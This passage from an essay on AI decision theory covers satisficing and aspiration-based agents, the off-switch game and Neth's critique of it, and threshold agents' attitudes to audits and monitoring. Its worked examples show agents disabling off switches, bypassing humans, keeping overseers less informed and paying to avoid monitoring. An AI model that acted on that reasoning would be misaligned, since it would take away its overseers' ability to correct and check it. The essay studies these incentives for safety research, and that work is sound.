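It is also a threshold agent again, so it can have reason to avoid information. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the paint is faulty, in which case the agent's best chance of success is 50%. If the paint is good, the agent can use a method that always works or one that works 95% of the time. If it uses the first method without testing the paint, its chance of success is 95% (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5). If it plans to test the paint and settle for the 95% method when the paint is good, its chance is 90.5% (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5). An agent that expects to settle like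 this would rather not test the paint.

### Carrying the target forward

Sally could keep her original requirement and work out the target it implies after each result. If she raises her target to 10 when she hears that she has won, she turns down the 9, and the news does her no harm. In general, the average of the targets after each signal, weighted by the signals' probabilities, must equal the original target. As in resolute choice, what she does now depends on outcomes that can no longer happen, but she has to remember only a number.

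The SatisfIA project, led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, developed a way to do this over many steps and calls the target an aspiration. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* sets out the simplest version, in which some measured quantity changes as the agent acts, and the agent has to make the expected total equal a given number. The agent has a model of its environment that gives the probability of each next state after each action.

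Before acting, the agent works backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve from each state and after each action. The range between them is the feasibility interval of that state or action. In each state, the agent then does the following:

1. It gives every action a target. This is the current target if it lies within the action's feasibility interval, and otherwise the nearest end of the interval.
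2. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current target and one whose target is at or above it.
3. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make their targets average to the current target.
4. It takes the chosen action and observes the new state.
5. It works out how far up the action's interval the action's target was, and sets its new target equally far up the new state's interval. This is the rescaling step.

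The example in *Aspiration-based designs 2* is a household robot that goes shopping for apples. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three, so the market's interval is 3 to 6. At home it has three options:

| Action | Result | Feasibility interval |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | Reaches the market | 3 to 6 |
| Take public transport | Reaches the market with probability 2/3, otherwise returns without apples | 2 to 4 |
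| Stay at home | No apples | 0 |

Suppose the robot takes public transport with an aspiration of 2.5 apples, which is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If it reaches the market, its new aspiration is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. Otherwise its new aspiration is 0. The average is still 2/3 × 3.75 + 1/3 × 0 = 2.5. To average 3.75 at the market, the robot buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two with probability 1/4. If it had kept its aspiration of 2.5, it would have bought one pack every time it arrived and averaged only 2 apples overall.

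The proof that the expected total is always preserved uses the fact that rescaling is linear. Let lo and hi be the ends of a feasibility interval, let a be the chosen action and s a possible next state, and let λ be how far up the action's interval its target lies, from 0 to 1. The new target is

target(s) = (1 − λ) × lo(s) + λ × hi(s)

The lowest expected total after an action is the average, over the possible next states, of what the agent gains on the way plus lo(s). The highest is the same average with hi(s). Averaging the gain plus the new target therefore gives

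(1 − λ) × lo(a) + λ × hi(a) = target(a)

The random choice in step 3 makes the action targets average to the state's target. At the end of the task, the agent can gain nothing more and the target is 0. Working backwards from there shows that the expected total from every state equals that state's target. The proof requires a correct model and a starting target within the first feasibility interval, but it works whichever actions the agent picks in step 2.

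Free information can't prevent this agent from reaching its target. Receiving a signal is another change of state, and because the agent could ignore the signal, it can still achieve every expected total that it could achieve without it. If Sally hears the result, she can average anything from 8.5 to 9. Her target of 9 is at the top of this range, so she has to act like a maximiser to reach it, and after winning she aims for the top of the range from 9 to 10. The agent that chose between 100 and 10 could average anything from 7.5 to 52.5 after learning the state. It doesn't have to maximise, because its target of 10 is only 1/18 of the way up this range. After good news its target becomes 15, which it meets by taking the 100 one time in 18.

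### Exact targets and ranges

The basic algorithm aims for an exact expected value, whereas a threshold agent only has to reach a minimum. SatisfIA's researchers chose an exact value because they don't assume that more of the measured quantity (such as the global mean temperature) is better, and an agent with only a minimum would be free to maximise.

If more is better, an exact target can force the agent to do damage. In the earlier example of giving up after bad news, the agent got 30 in the good state and had to choose between 8 and −100 in the bad state. Always taking the 8 gives it an average of 19. To average exactly 10, it has to take the −100 one time in six after bad news. It would run the same risk without the news, so the information doesn't cause the damage. An agent that needed an average of at least 10 could always take the 8.

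Reaching the right average is also weak evidence that an agent is safe. The easiest way to reach it is to decide at random, at the start, whether to maximise or minimise throughout. *Aspiration-based designs 2* points out that a system asked to restore the pre-industrial climate might then choose between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. In *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, Armstrong similarly worries that agents that must keep expected utility within a range could mix an extreme policy with a random, inefficient one.

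The aspiration algorithm can often avoid extremes by choosing actions whose intervals contain the current target. But if it has to move an action's target to the end of the interval, taking that action commits the agent to maximising or minimising from then on. For example, if the robot with an aspiration of 2.5 chose between walking and staying at home, it would walk with probability 5/6 and buy the smallest amount whenever it walked. Rescaling the targets of actions as well would avoid extremes more often, but the results would vary more. An agent that can buy up to one apple a day for two days, and wants one in total, would end up with none or two half the time.

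Dima and colleagues extended the algorithm in 2024 to several quantities and to ranges of acceptable totals. With two quantities, the achievable pairs of expected totals form a polygon, which may have many corners. The algorithm replaces it with a triangle whose corners are the results of three reference policies. After each step, it matches the corners of the old triangle to those of the new one to find the new centre of the acceptable region. It then moves the region there and shrinks it if it doesn't fit in the new triangle. To choose an action, the agent picks one candidate freely, for example by a safety criterion, and adds others that can shift the expected totals in each direction. It then chooses among these actions at random, with probabilities that keep the expected totals acceptable and make the freely picked action as likely as possible.

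A range can also express a minimum, if its upper end is the highest total the agent can achieve. But the range can shrink or move, so the agent may not remain free to reach that upper end. Dima and colleagues note that an agent that starts as a satisficer may therefore avoid maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

This is not always an improvement. If the agent that may have to choose between 8 and −100 needs at least 10, its acceptable range is 10 to 19. The algorithm uses the middle of this range as its centre, and gives the agent a range of −5.5 to 3.5 after bad news. The agent then has to take the −100 at least one time in 24. Dima and colleagues mention that, for a single quantity, one can instead rescale both ends of the range. The range after bad news is then −10 to 8, so the agent may always take the 8.

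### Requirements that hold only on average

When an agent carries its target forward, good luck in one case can allow it to behave badly in another. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, discuss a robot that may enter a narrow passage near people. A limit set at the start on the robot's average collision risk may not protect the people in the passage. For example, if the limit is 1% and half of the robot's trips carry no risk, it may run a 2% risk on the others.

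Gan and Mandal therefore require the expected future cost to stay within a limit after every history that can occur. Their agent also carries a target forward, but the target is a pair of numbers, an expected reward and an expected cost. The agent must still be able to achieve both without breaking any later limit, and it needs to remember only the current pair. They prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy that violates the limits only slightly. If the agent's choices may depend only on its current state, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known or expected.

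If the same minimum applied after every history, Sally would again have her reason not to listen. A similar rule kept Armstrong's agent from counting its paperclips. Gan and Mandal allow different limits in different states, so Sally's designer could lower the minimum to 8 after a loss, but would have to foresee that case.

### Experiments with aspirations

*Aspiration-based Q-Learning* describes a 2023 attempt to train agents to meet an aspiration by learning instead of planning with a ready-made model. The first versions showed promise when the agents chose repeatedly between options with noisy rewards, but did poorly in more complex environments. Rescaling requires accurate estimates of how much each action can yield, whereas a maximiser only has to learn which action is best. Early in training, the agents' estimates were too low, so they began each episode by collecting as much reward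 as possible and overshot their target. They later learned to avoid reward towards the end of the episode. With a revised algorithm and ten times as much training, rescaling did as well as a simpler method in the repeated-choice task and a small boat-racing game, but the revised algorithm still did poorly in another small environment.

The simpler method lowers the agent's target by the amount the agent has already received. It made training more stable, but it can leave the agent with a target it can't reach. It would not help Sally, because she has received no paperclips when the coin lands. Her target would stay at 9, so she would take the 9 after winning and average 8.5 again.

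Heitzig then switched to agents that plan with a given model, which worked much better according to *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*. That introduction leaves open how to stop an aspiration-based agent from getting other agents to maximise for it, so the project has not solved the problem of an agent building a separate maximiser. Dima and colleagues tested the search for reference policies in randomly generated environments and found that the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities. They also mention preliminary experiments suggesting that learning can work for a single quantity. Heitzig's later *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) concerns an agent that softly maximises a measure of human power, so it does not test aspirations. None of these experiments gave an agent the choice of refusing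 a signal.

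## Deferring to a human as a way of learning

When a person can stop an AI system before it acts, the system can learn something about what the person wants from whether they stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, argued that a machine that is unsure of human preferences therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes their approach as one standard solution to building AI systems that people can shut down. The approach depends on the machine valuing information, which agents that violate independence don't always do.

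### The off-switch game

A robot told to fetch coffee can't do so once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a way to adjust a machine's utility function so that it would let people switch it off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result of that work was a machine that is indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

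The off-switch game instead assumes that the robot wants to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know what that is. The robot can take one action, which is worth U to the human. U may be positive or negative, and only the human knows it. The robot has three options:

1. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U.
2. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
3. It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human then either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

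A rational human lets the robot go ahead unless U is negative. Deferring therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is E(max(U, 0)). This is never less than E(U), the value of acting, or 0, the value of switching off. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth retells an example by Stuart Russell, who helped devise the game. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she says no. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 =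 18. This is 8 more than booking without asking, because her "no" prevents a 40% chance of losing 20 on average.

Rob should ask even when it is confident. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel, and booking without asking is worth 40. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so it is still better, but only by 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem that information never has negative expected value. The reasoning holds because the human's choice depends on U. If the robot were instead left running at random with probability p, waiting would be worth p × E(U), which is never more than the value of the better option, acting or switching off.

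### Humans who make mistakes

Real people don't always make the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler would not understand a problem with its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. In general, a robot that is certain of U has no reason to defer to someone who might decide wrongly.

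To study cases in between, they model a human whose mistakes happen mostly when little is at stake. She approves an action worth U with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, she approves an action worth 50 about 99% of the time and an action worth 10 about 73% of the time. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, deferring beats the robot's next best option by

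σ² × E(slope) − |μ| × Pr(override)

The slope is how fast her chance of approving rises as U rises, so the first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her choices respond to U. The second term is the loss that overrides, meaning decisions that go against the robot's best guess, would cause if they were unrelated to U. It is large when the robot expects acting to be very good or very bad and the human is still likely to overrule it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a model where the human first communicates a preference and the robot estimates her utilities from it. It similarly concludes that if she is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

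Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it wouldn't know which actions to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified, and excess uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the off switch is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot that could learn about U in other ways might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

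### Neth's critique

Neth argues that the result depends on three strong assumptions: that Rob maximises expected utility, that Rob is certain to update its beliefs correctly, and that Alice's answer reveals what she wants. An agent that violates independence or distrusts its own updating may not value learning, so Rob might not ask. Many people pay special attention to the worst case, and designers may want AI systems to do the same for that reason. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a capable system has good reason to doubt that it will always update correctly.

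In the basic game, though, neither feature is enough to stop Rob from asking. Whatever the hotel is worth to Alice, asking gives her at least as much as booking blind or doing nothing, so any agent that satisfies dominance will be willing to ask. The cautious agent who squares probabilities values a uniform range at the point one third of the way up it. If the range is −40 to 60, this agent values booking blind at about −6.7 and asking at 7.2. Doubts about updating don't matter either if Alice's answer takes effect automatically, because Rob has nothing to decide after hearing it.

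An unreliable human can make the cautious agent refuse to defer. The oil well example becomes an off-switch game if a human who judges wells correctly 70% of the time has to approve the purchase. An expected utility maximiser defers to her, but the cautious agent switches itself off, just as it would rather not hear from an equally unreliable geologist. Switching itself off gives up a useful action, but it doesn't take control away from the human.

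Neth's more damaging objection applies even to a Rob that meets every condition of Good's theorem. Suppose that with probability ε Alice's answer is the opposite of what she really wants. Rob may have misheard her, or she may be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. For the confident Rob, whose range is −10 to 90, asking is now worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This is less than the 40 from booking without asking if ε is more than about 1.2%. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, Rob won't ask if it is confident enough.

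The 1.2% limit depends heavily on the stakes. Let G be the expected gain from the cases where the action is good, and L the expected loss from the cases where it is bad. Rob prefers asking to acting as long as ε is below L / (G + L). For the confident Rob, G is 40.5 and L is only 0.5, because Alice can't lose more than 10. For the less confident Rob, whose range is −40 to 60, G is 18 and L is 8, so it will ask even if up to about 31% of her answers mislead. A robot that thought a mistake would be catastrophic would ask an even less reliable human. When the range is −10 to 90, the cautious agent tolerates an error rate of about 2%, slightly more than the maximiser, because booking without asking is the riskier choice.

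Rob can refuse to ask without contradicting Good's theorem, because deferring, unlike just learning Alice's answer, means it can't book after a "no". Suppose 2% of answers mislead and the confident Rob hears "no". There is then an 84% chance that Alice really dislikes the hotel, but she would lose only 5 on average if she does and gain 45 if she doesn't. Booking is still worth about 2.8, so Rob would book if it could. Hearing the answer and being free to ignore it is therefore worth 40, the same as booking without asking, while deferring is worth about 39.7.

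Neth grants that overriding Alice when her answer is probably a mistake or matters little is rational from Rob's point of view, and that it looks acceptable to others if Rob's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to protect people from robots whose designers failed to specify human preferences correctly. If signals can mislead, the designers also have to give Rob the right starting beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard as specifying them.

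Neth adapts another of Russell's examples, in which a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. The formula above implies that a robot that took the possible loss seriously would ask first. The danger is a robot that is wrongly confident that people won't mind. Neth accepts that Rob might almost always defer, but replies that a single failure could be irreversible and that misleading signals are too common to assume failures will be rare.

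Neth describes a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that AI systems will be safe. Strong assumptions about how the systems reason allow interesting proofs, but real systems may not satisfy them, and weaker assumptions that cover more systems prove much less.

### A threshold agent in the hotel example

Suppose Rob is a threshold agent instead of a maximiser. The calculations for threshold agents below apply the two rules to the numbers in the published examples and do not come from a published study. Alice answers accurately, and for now her answers take effect automatically. With a range of −40 to 60, booking is worth 10, doing nothing is worth 0 and asking is worth 18.

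| Threshold t | Two-class rule | Capped-expectation rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | Indifferent among all three options | Indifferent among all three options |
| Above 0, up to 10 | Indifferent between booking and asking | Indifferent between booking and asking |
| Above 10, up to 18 | Must ask | Must ask |
| Above 18 | Indifferent among all three options | Asks |

Neither rule gives Rob a reason to avoid asking, because asking has the highest expected value and neither rule ranks a higher expected value below a lower one. But if the threshold is 10 or less, Rob also has no reason to ask, because booking without asking already meets the threshold and the 8 that Alice's answer would add makes no difference to Rob.

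The two-class rule requires Rob to ask only when t is above the value of the best option without asking and no higher than the value of asking. The width of this interval equals the value Alice's answer would have for a maximiser. With a range of −10 to 90, t would have to be above 40 and at most 40.5. A designer who fixes one threshold for many tasks would be very unlikely to hit such intervals. Under the capped-expectation rule, a very high threshold would make Rob ask in every task, but Rob would then be a maximiser in practice. A low threshold was supposed to make the agent safe, but it also removes the agent's reason to ask.

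Whether Rob asks Alice then depends on how it breaks ties. If Rob chooses at random between booking and asking, it books without asking her half the time. If it prefers whichever acceptable option takes fewer steps, it never asks.

A designer could also make Rob break ties in favour of asking, and Rob's slack would make this preference very robust. With the same range of −10 to 90, a maximiser stops asking if asking reduces utility by more than 0.5, or if more than 1.2% of the answers mislead. A threshold agent with t = 5 that favours asking stops only if the reduction exceeds 35.5, or if more than about 87% of the answers mislead. Rob would therefore still defer to Alice at error rates where obeying her would be foolish. The same slack would let a Rob with the opposite tie-breaking give up as much as 35 in utility to disable its off switch.

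### Hearing the answer and then choosing

Suppose Alice's answer is only advice, and Rob chooses what to do after hearing it. Let t = 5 and the range be −40 to 60. If Alice says yes, booking is worth 30 and Rob books. If she says no, booking is worth −20 and stopping is worth 0. Neither value reaches 5, so under the two-class rule Rob is indifferent between obeying her and ignoring her. Under the capped-expectation rule, Rob prefers 0 to −20 and obeys.

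The two-class agent has this problem at every positive threshold. After an accurate "no", acting is worth less than 0 and stopping is worth 0, so neither is acceptable. If the threshold is lowered to 0, stopping becomes acceptable and Rob has to obey a "no" once it hears one, but it has no reason to ask.

This indifference doesn't make Rob avoid Alice's answer. If Rob obeys a "no" with probability q, listening is worth 10 + 8q, which is never less than the 10 from booking blind. Listening therefore can't take Rob below a threshold of 5. If the threshold is above 10, booking blind already falls short of it, and listening can't make the result worse. To reach a threshold of 14, for example, Rob would have to obey at least half the time. If it expected to obey less often, it would want Alice's answer to take effect automatically.

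Carrying the target forward, as aspiration-based agents do, doesn't give Rob a reason to obey when t is 5. Booking regardless of Alice's answer is worth 10, more than Rob needs, so Rob is still free to book if she says "no". Carrying the target forward protects an agent from news that would take it below its target, but doesn't give it a reason to do better than the target.

Rob can actively prefer not to hear Alice's answer if it would accept a less valuable option. Suppose it could also book a cheap room, worth 6 if Alice would like the hotel and 0 if she would not. Without her answer, the cheap room is worth 3.6 and only the hotel reaches the threshold of 5. If she says yes, both rooms are acceptable. If Rob always takes the cheapest acceptable option, it will book the cheap room after a "yes" and do nothing after a "no". Listening therefore has an expected value of 3.6, which is below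 the threshold, so under either rule Rob would rather book the hotel without hearing from her. A capped-expectation Rob that chose the hotel at least 10% of the time after a "yes" would not have this reason to avoid the answer.

In these examples, a threshold agent therefore loses interest in the human's answer far more often than it wants to avoid it. It loses interest whenever it can reach a positive threshold without asking, but it avoids the answer only if it can settle for a lesser option and its tie-breaking favours that option strongly enough.

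If Alice's "yes" committed Rob to the hotel and her "no" to doing nothing, asking would again be worth 18, and even the Rob that likes cheap rooms would be willing to ask. By contrast, a maximiser that doubts Alice will listen to her advice but may refuse to be bound by it. Neth notes that misleading signals can make a robot refuse to defer if the answer takes effect automatically, and that aversion to information can make it refuse if it chooses after hearing the answer.

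### When the robot knows something the human does not

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. But an AI system with more sensors or faster computation may know a lot that the human doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) let the human and the assistant each observe only part of the situation. As in the original game, the assistant can act, wait for the human or shut itself off, both sides want the same outcome, and asking is free.

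In the main example, a human wants to delete some files, and the assistant has code that would do it. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy (written for 1.0) or modern (written for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
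| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from its question. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where running it is worth 2. The expected payoff is 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but now the only combination they avoid is the one that loses 5. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4, the highest they can achieve. The best policy therefore has the assistant sometimes bypass a perfectly rational human, even though this occasionally leads to a loss of 1.

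Because the assistant asks only about modern code, the human can also tell which code it has by whether it asks. Garber and colleagues describe deferring as implicit communication, which works only if the assistant doesn't ask every time.

A low threshold could in principle allow more deference here. If the assistant needs an expected payoff of only 1 and judges its plan before it sees the code, it can plan to ask every time. But if it applies the threshold again after seeing legacy code, asking is worth −0.5, because the human would agree only on version 2.0. Running the code is worth 1, so the assistant has to bypass her.

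If the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, always asking is among the best policies. The assistant never needs to ask if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a human who sees only the first digit of the version number gets an expected payoff of 1, and the assistant asks about both types of code. If she sees the whole number, the payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant asks about only one type, because her extra knowledge allows a better division of labour in which it asks less. Giving the assistant less information can also make it ask less.

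Communication has similar effects. Garber and colleagues add a round of free messages before anyone acts. If both sides play as well as possible, a larger set of messages never lowers the expected payoff. If the assistant can report everything it has seen, always deferring is among the best policies. If the human can report everything, the assistant never has to defer. With limited communication, however, the assistant can defer less when it has more messages available or when the human has fewer. A channel that can't carry a full report may therefore reduce deference, even though it makes both sides better off.

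These results assume that the human understands what the assistant's question implies. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores this and decides as if nobody had asked. In that case, giving the human more information can lower the payoff, though giving the assistant more still never does. The assistant may then have a reason to keep her less informed, even though they want the same outcome and neither violates independence.

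Garber and colleagues see reason to worry when the best joint policy involves bypassing the human. By definition, that policy gives her the highest expected payoff, but they note that the payoff in the model may leave out some of what she cares about. They leave open how often cases like theirs arise in practice.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example in which failing to ask is harmful. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is failing and the stack will probably fall, which the operator can't see. The grasp is worth −840 to her if the bracket is failing and 430 if it is sound. She thinks the chance of such a hazard is 30%, so she values the grasp at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. If the robot asked, she would trust it and tell it to go ahead. Asking carries a penalty of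 100 and would change nothing, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and the stack falls.

If the operator understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it. This understanding would raise their expected payoff by 96 compared with never asking, even though the robot is unsure whether she is the kind of operator who would mind. Tong shows that they can reach this understanding over repeated rounds, either because the operator learns from what happens after the robot acts or because she learns to take its questions as warnings. The robot in this model can only act or ask. Because it can't drop its own proposal, it goes ahead with a grasp it knows is dangerous.

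*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds on Garber and colleagues' game but makes the assistant defer by giving it several separate utilities, rather than by relying on the value of information. One of these utilities penalises any first move that permanently removes later options. The paper proves that a small set of such utilities guarantees that the assistant accepts correction in an adapted one-round version of the game. A tie-breaking rule in favour of asking would have a similar effect on a threshold agent, since the agent would ask even when the answer is worth nothing to it.

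## Monitoring, audits and the evidence from current AI systems

An agent can learn about the world, as the investor does from the geologist's survey. It can also learn from the answer when it asks before acting, as the robot does, and it can learn about its own work from tests, audits and corrections. Its overseers can learn about the agent by reading its logs or watching it act. The results on information aversion concern only what the agent itself learns, so they don't predict whether it will object when people watch it.

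### Audits of the agent's own work

The calculations about audits and monitoring follow from the definitions of the decision rules and do not come from a published study.

Suppose a threshold agent with t = 10 has drafted a program that is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Finishing it carefully is worth 30 if the draft is sound and 4 if it is flawed. Finishing it quickly is worth 10 if the draft is sound and 4 if it is flawed. Without more information, the agent has to finish carefully, which has an expected value of 17. An audit would tell it whether the draft is sound. If the agent expects to settle for the quick finish when the audit finds the draft sound, reading the audit has an expected value of only 7, so it prefers not to read it.

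The agent can stay ignorant by not reading the audit. Its expected value is then 17, the same as with no audit, so it has a reason to prevent the audit only if it will learn the result anyway. In that case, the two-class agent would give up as much as 7 to prevent the audit, and the capped-expectation agent would give up any amount less than 10.

The auditors can remove this motive. They could deliver the result after the agent has finished, but then the agent could no longer use it to correct anything. They could also give the agent a good way to respond to bad news. Suppose the agent could start again and produce a program worth 12, whatever the state of the draft. It would then have an acceptable option after either result, and its expected value would be 11 even if it chose the quick finish after good news. It would have no reason to avoid the audit, but also no reason to read it, because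 finishing carefully already meets the threshold. A maximiser would want the result, since starting again only when the draft is flawed raises its expected value from 17 to 21.

The cautious agent who squares probabilities might refuse a test of her own work because it is not reliable enough, just as she refused the report from the geologist who was only 70% reliable.

### What monitoring costs the agent

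Monitoring may give an agent no information, but it still matters to the agent if it changes what happens. For example, the overseers may stop the task. Suppose a task is worth 40 to an agent if nobody monitors it. If monitoring brings a 37.5% chance that the overseers stop the task before it yields anything, the monitored task is worth 25.

| Agent | Attitude to monitoring | What it would give up to avoid monitoring |
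|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Prefers none | Anything less than 15 |
| t = 20, either rule | Indifferent | No reason to give up anything |
| t = 30, two-class rule | Prefers none | Up to 10 |
| t = 30, capped-expectation rule | Prefers none | Anything less than 15 |
| t = 50, two-class rule | Indifferent | No reason to give up anything |
| t = 50, capped-expectation rule | Prefers none | Anything less than 15 |

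The maximiser satisfies independence and welcomes all free information, but it objects to monitoring more than most of the threshold agents do. An agent's attitude to information is therefore a poor guide to its attitude to monitoring.

The agent with t = 20 tolerates monitoring but doesn't support it. If monitoring reduced the task's value by more than 5 beyond the 15 already lost, the monitored task would fall below the agent's threshold, and the agent would prefer to avoid monitoring. If monitoring instead improved its work and made the task worth 45, a maximiser would want to be monitored, while this agent would still be indifferent. A designer could make it break ties in favour of monitoring, and it would then accept monitoring as long as the monitored task was worth at least 20. To get the same result from a maximiser, the designer would have to make the monitored task worth at least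 15 more.

Overseers may also act on the results of an audit. The agent then can't avoid the consequences by leaving the results unread, so it has to compare the downsides of its options, as it would with monitoring.

### Whether AI systems follow a decision rule

These predictions apply only to systems with reasonably stable preferences between lotteries. Neth grants that nothing in the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, "obviously corresponds" to a decision rule such as maximising expected utility. Developers train a language model to predict text and then adjust it with further training, and none of these steps sets a threshold or a function for weighting probabilities.

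Some AI safety researchers have argued that capable systems will end up maximising expected utility anyway. They say "coherence theorems" show that any other agent will sometimes pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

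Money-pump arguments concern dominated strategies, but they rely on assumptions about how the agent chooses. Thornley considers an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, even if someone adds a dollar to the egg. This agent violates completeness. It might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, and this policy never requires it to act against its preferences. Gustafsson's money-pump argument for independence assumes completeness, so it doesn't apply to this agent.

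This defence doesn't apply to the cautious agent and the threshold agents, because their preferences are complete. But the sure losses described earlier affect them only if they judge their remaining options afresh at each step. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained system has such preferences and whether it chooses in this way.

### How language models choose between lotteries

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on all four axioms. To test independence, the researchers asked a model to choose between two options, mixed both with the same third lottery, and checked whether its preference changed. For example, one question offered a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Models that reason at length before answering complied with the axioms more often than models that answer at once. *Revealed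 Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) summarises the result as widespread violations that become much less common with more reasoning.

The independence test was easy. Its prompts told the models to maximise their monetary gain, so it measured whether a model could pursue a given goal, not what it would choose without that instruction. In the example, the first option is also better than the second on any reasonable view of risk, so even the cautious agent would pass.

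Puutio and Do used lotteries like Allais's, which are harder. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, GPT-Mini and DeepSeek on independence and three other standards of rationality, and collected 1,600 answers in all. On average, the models violated independence 36% of the time, which Puutio and Do consider close to human results.

Such a rate is hard to interpret because language models don't always give the same answer to the same question. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) examines this problem for choices that are partly random. For example, suppose a model always prefers the safe option but sometimes answers wrongly. Mixing both options with a third lottery makes them more alike, so mistakes may become more common. If the model answers correctly 90% of the time before the mixing and 60% after it, it will choose the safe option and then the gamble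 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of the time, and the reverse only 6% of the time. This looks like the Allais pattern even though the model's preferences satisfy independence.

More recent reasoning models often behave much like maximisers of expected money. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. Among the leading models, the choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 correlated at between 0.86 and 1 with those of an agent that maximises expected payoff. For conversational models the correlation was below 0.5. For people it was 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected utility. Conversational models also changed their answers when the options appeared in a different order. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that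 training in mathematical reasoning explains much of the difference between reasoning and conversational models.

Earlier results fit this trend. According to *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), GPT-3 showed the certainty effect, the extra weight that many people give sure outcomes in Allais's example, and later research found weaker biases in GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo. But no single theory fits every model. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) found that prospect theory, an account of how people depart from expected utility, often predicts the choices of language models, and that the models' willingness to take risks depends heavily on the scenario. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that neither expected utility nor a version of prospect theory captures the preferences of the small model Gemma-2-9B.

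A model may not have one stable ranking of lotteries. The essay *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes an experiment with 28 pairs of gambles and 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The models tended to choose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. Wakker's argument assumes that an agent ranks lotteries the same way however it is asked. If a model doesn't, we can't use its answers to one kind of question to predict what information it will refuse.

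Prompts can also change a model's attitude to risk. Tak and colleagues found that the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B gambled almost exactly when gambling had the higher expected value, even without being told to maximise money. When prompted to act as a frightened person, it almost never gambled. Most of the models they tested were also very averse to unknown probabilities, and nearly always preferred an urn with a known even split to one with an unknown mix. This aversion may matter more for refusing information than the Allais pattern does, since an agent that judges each option by its worst possible probabilities can also have reason to refuse free information.

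### Whether language models refuse information

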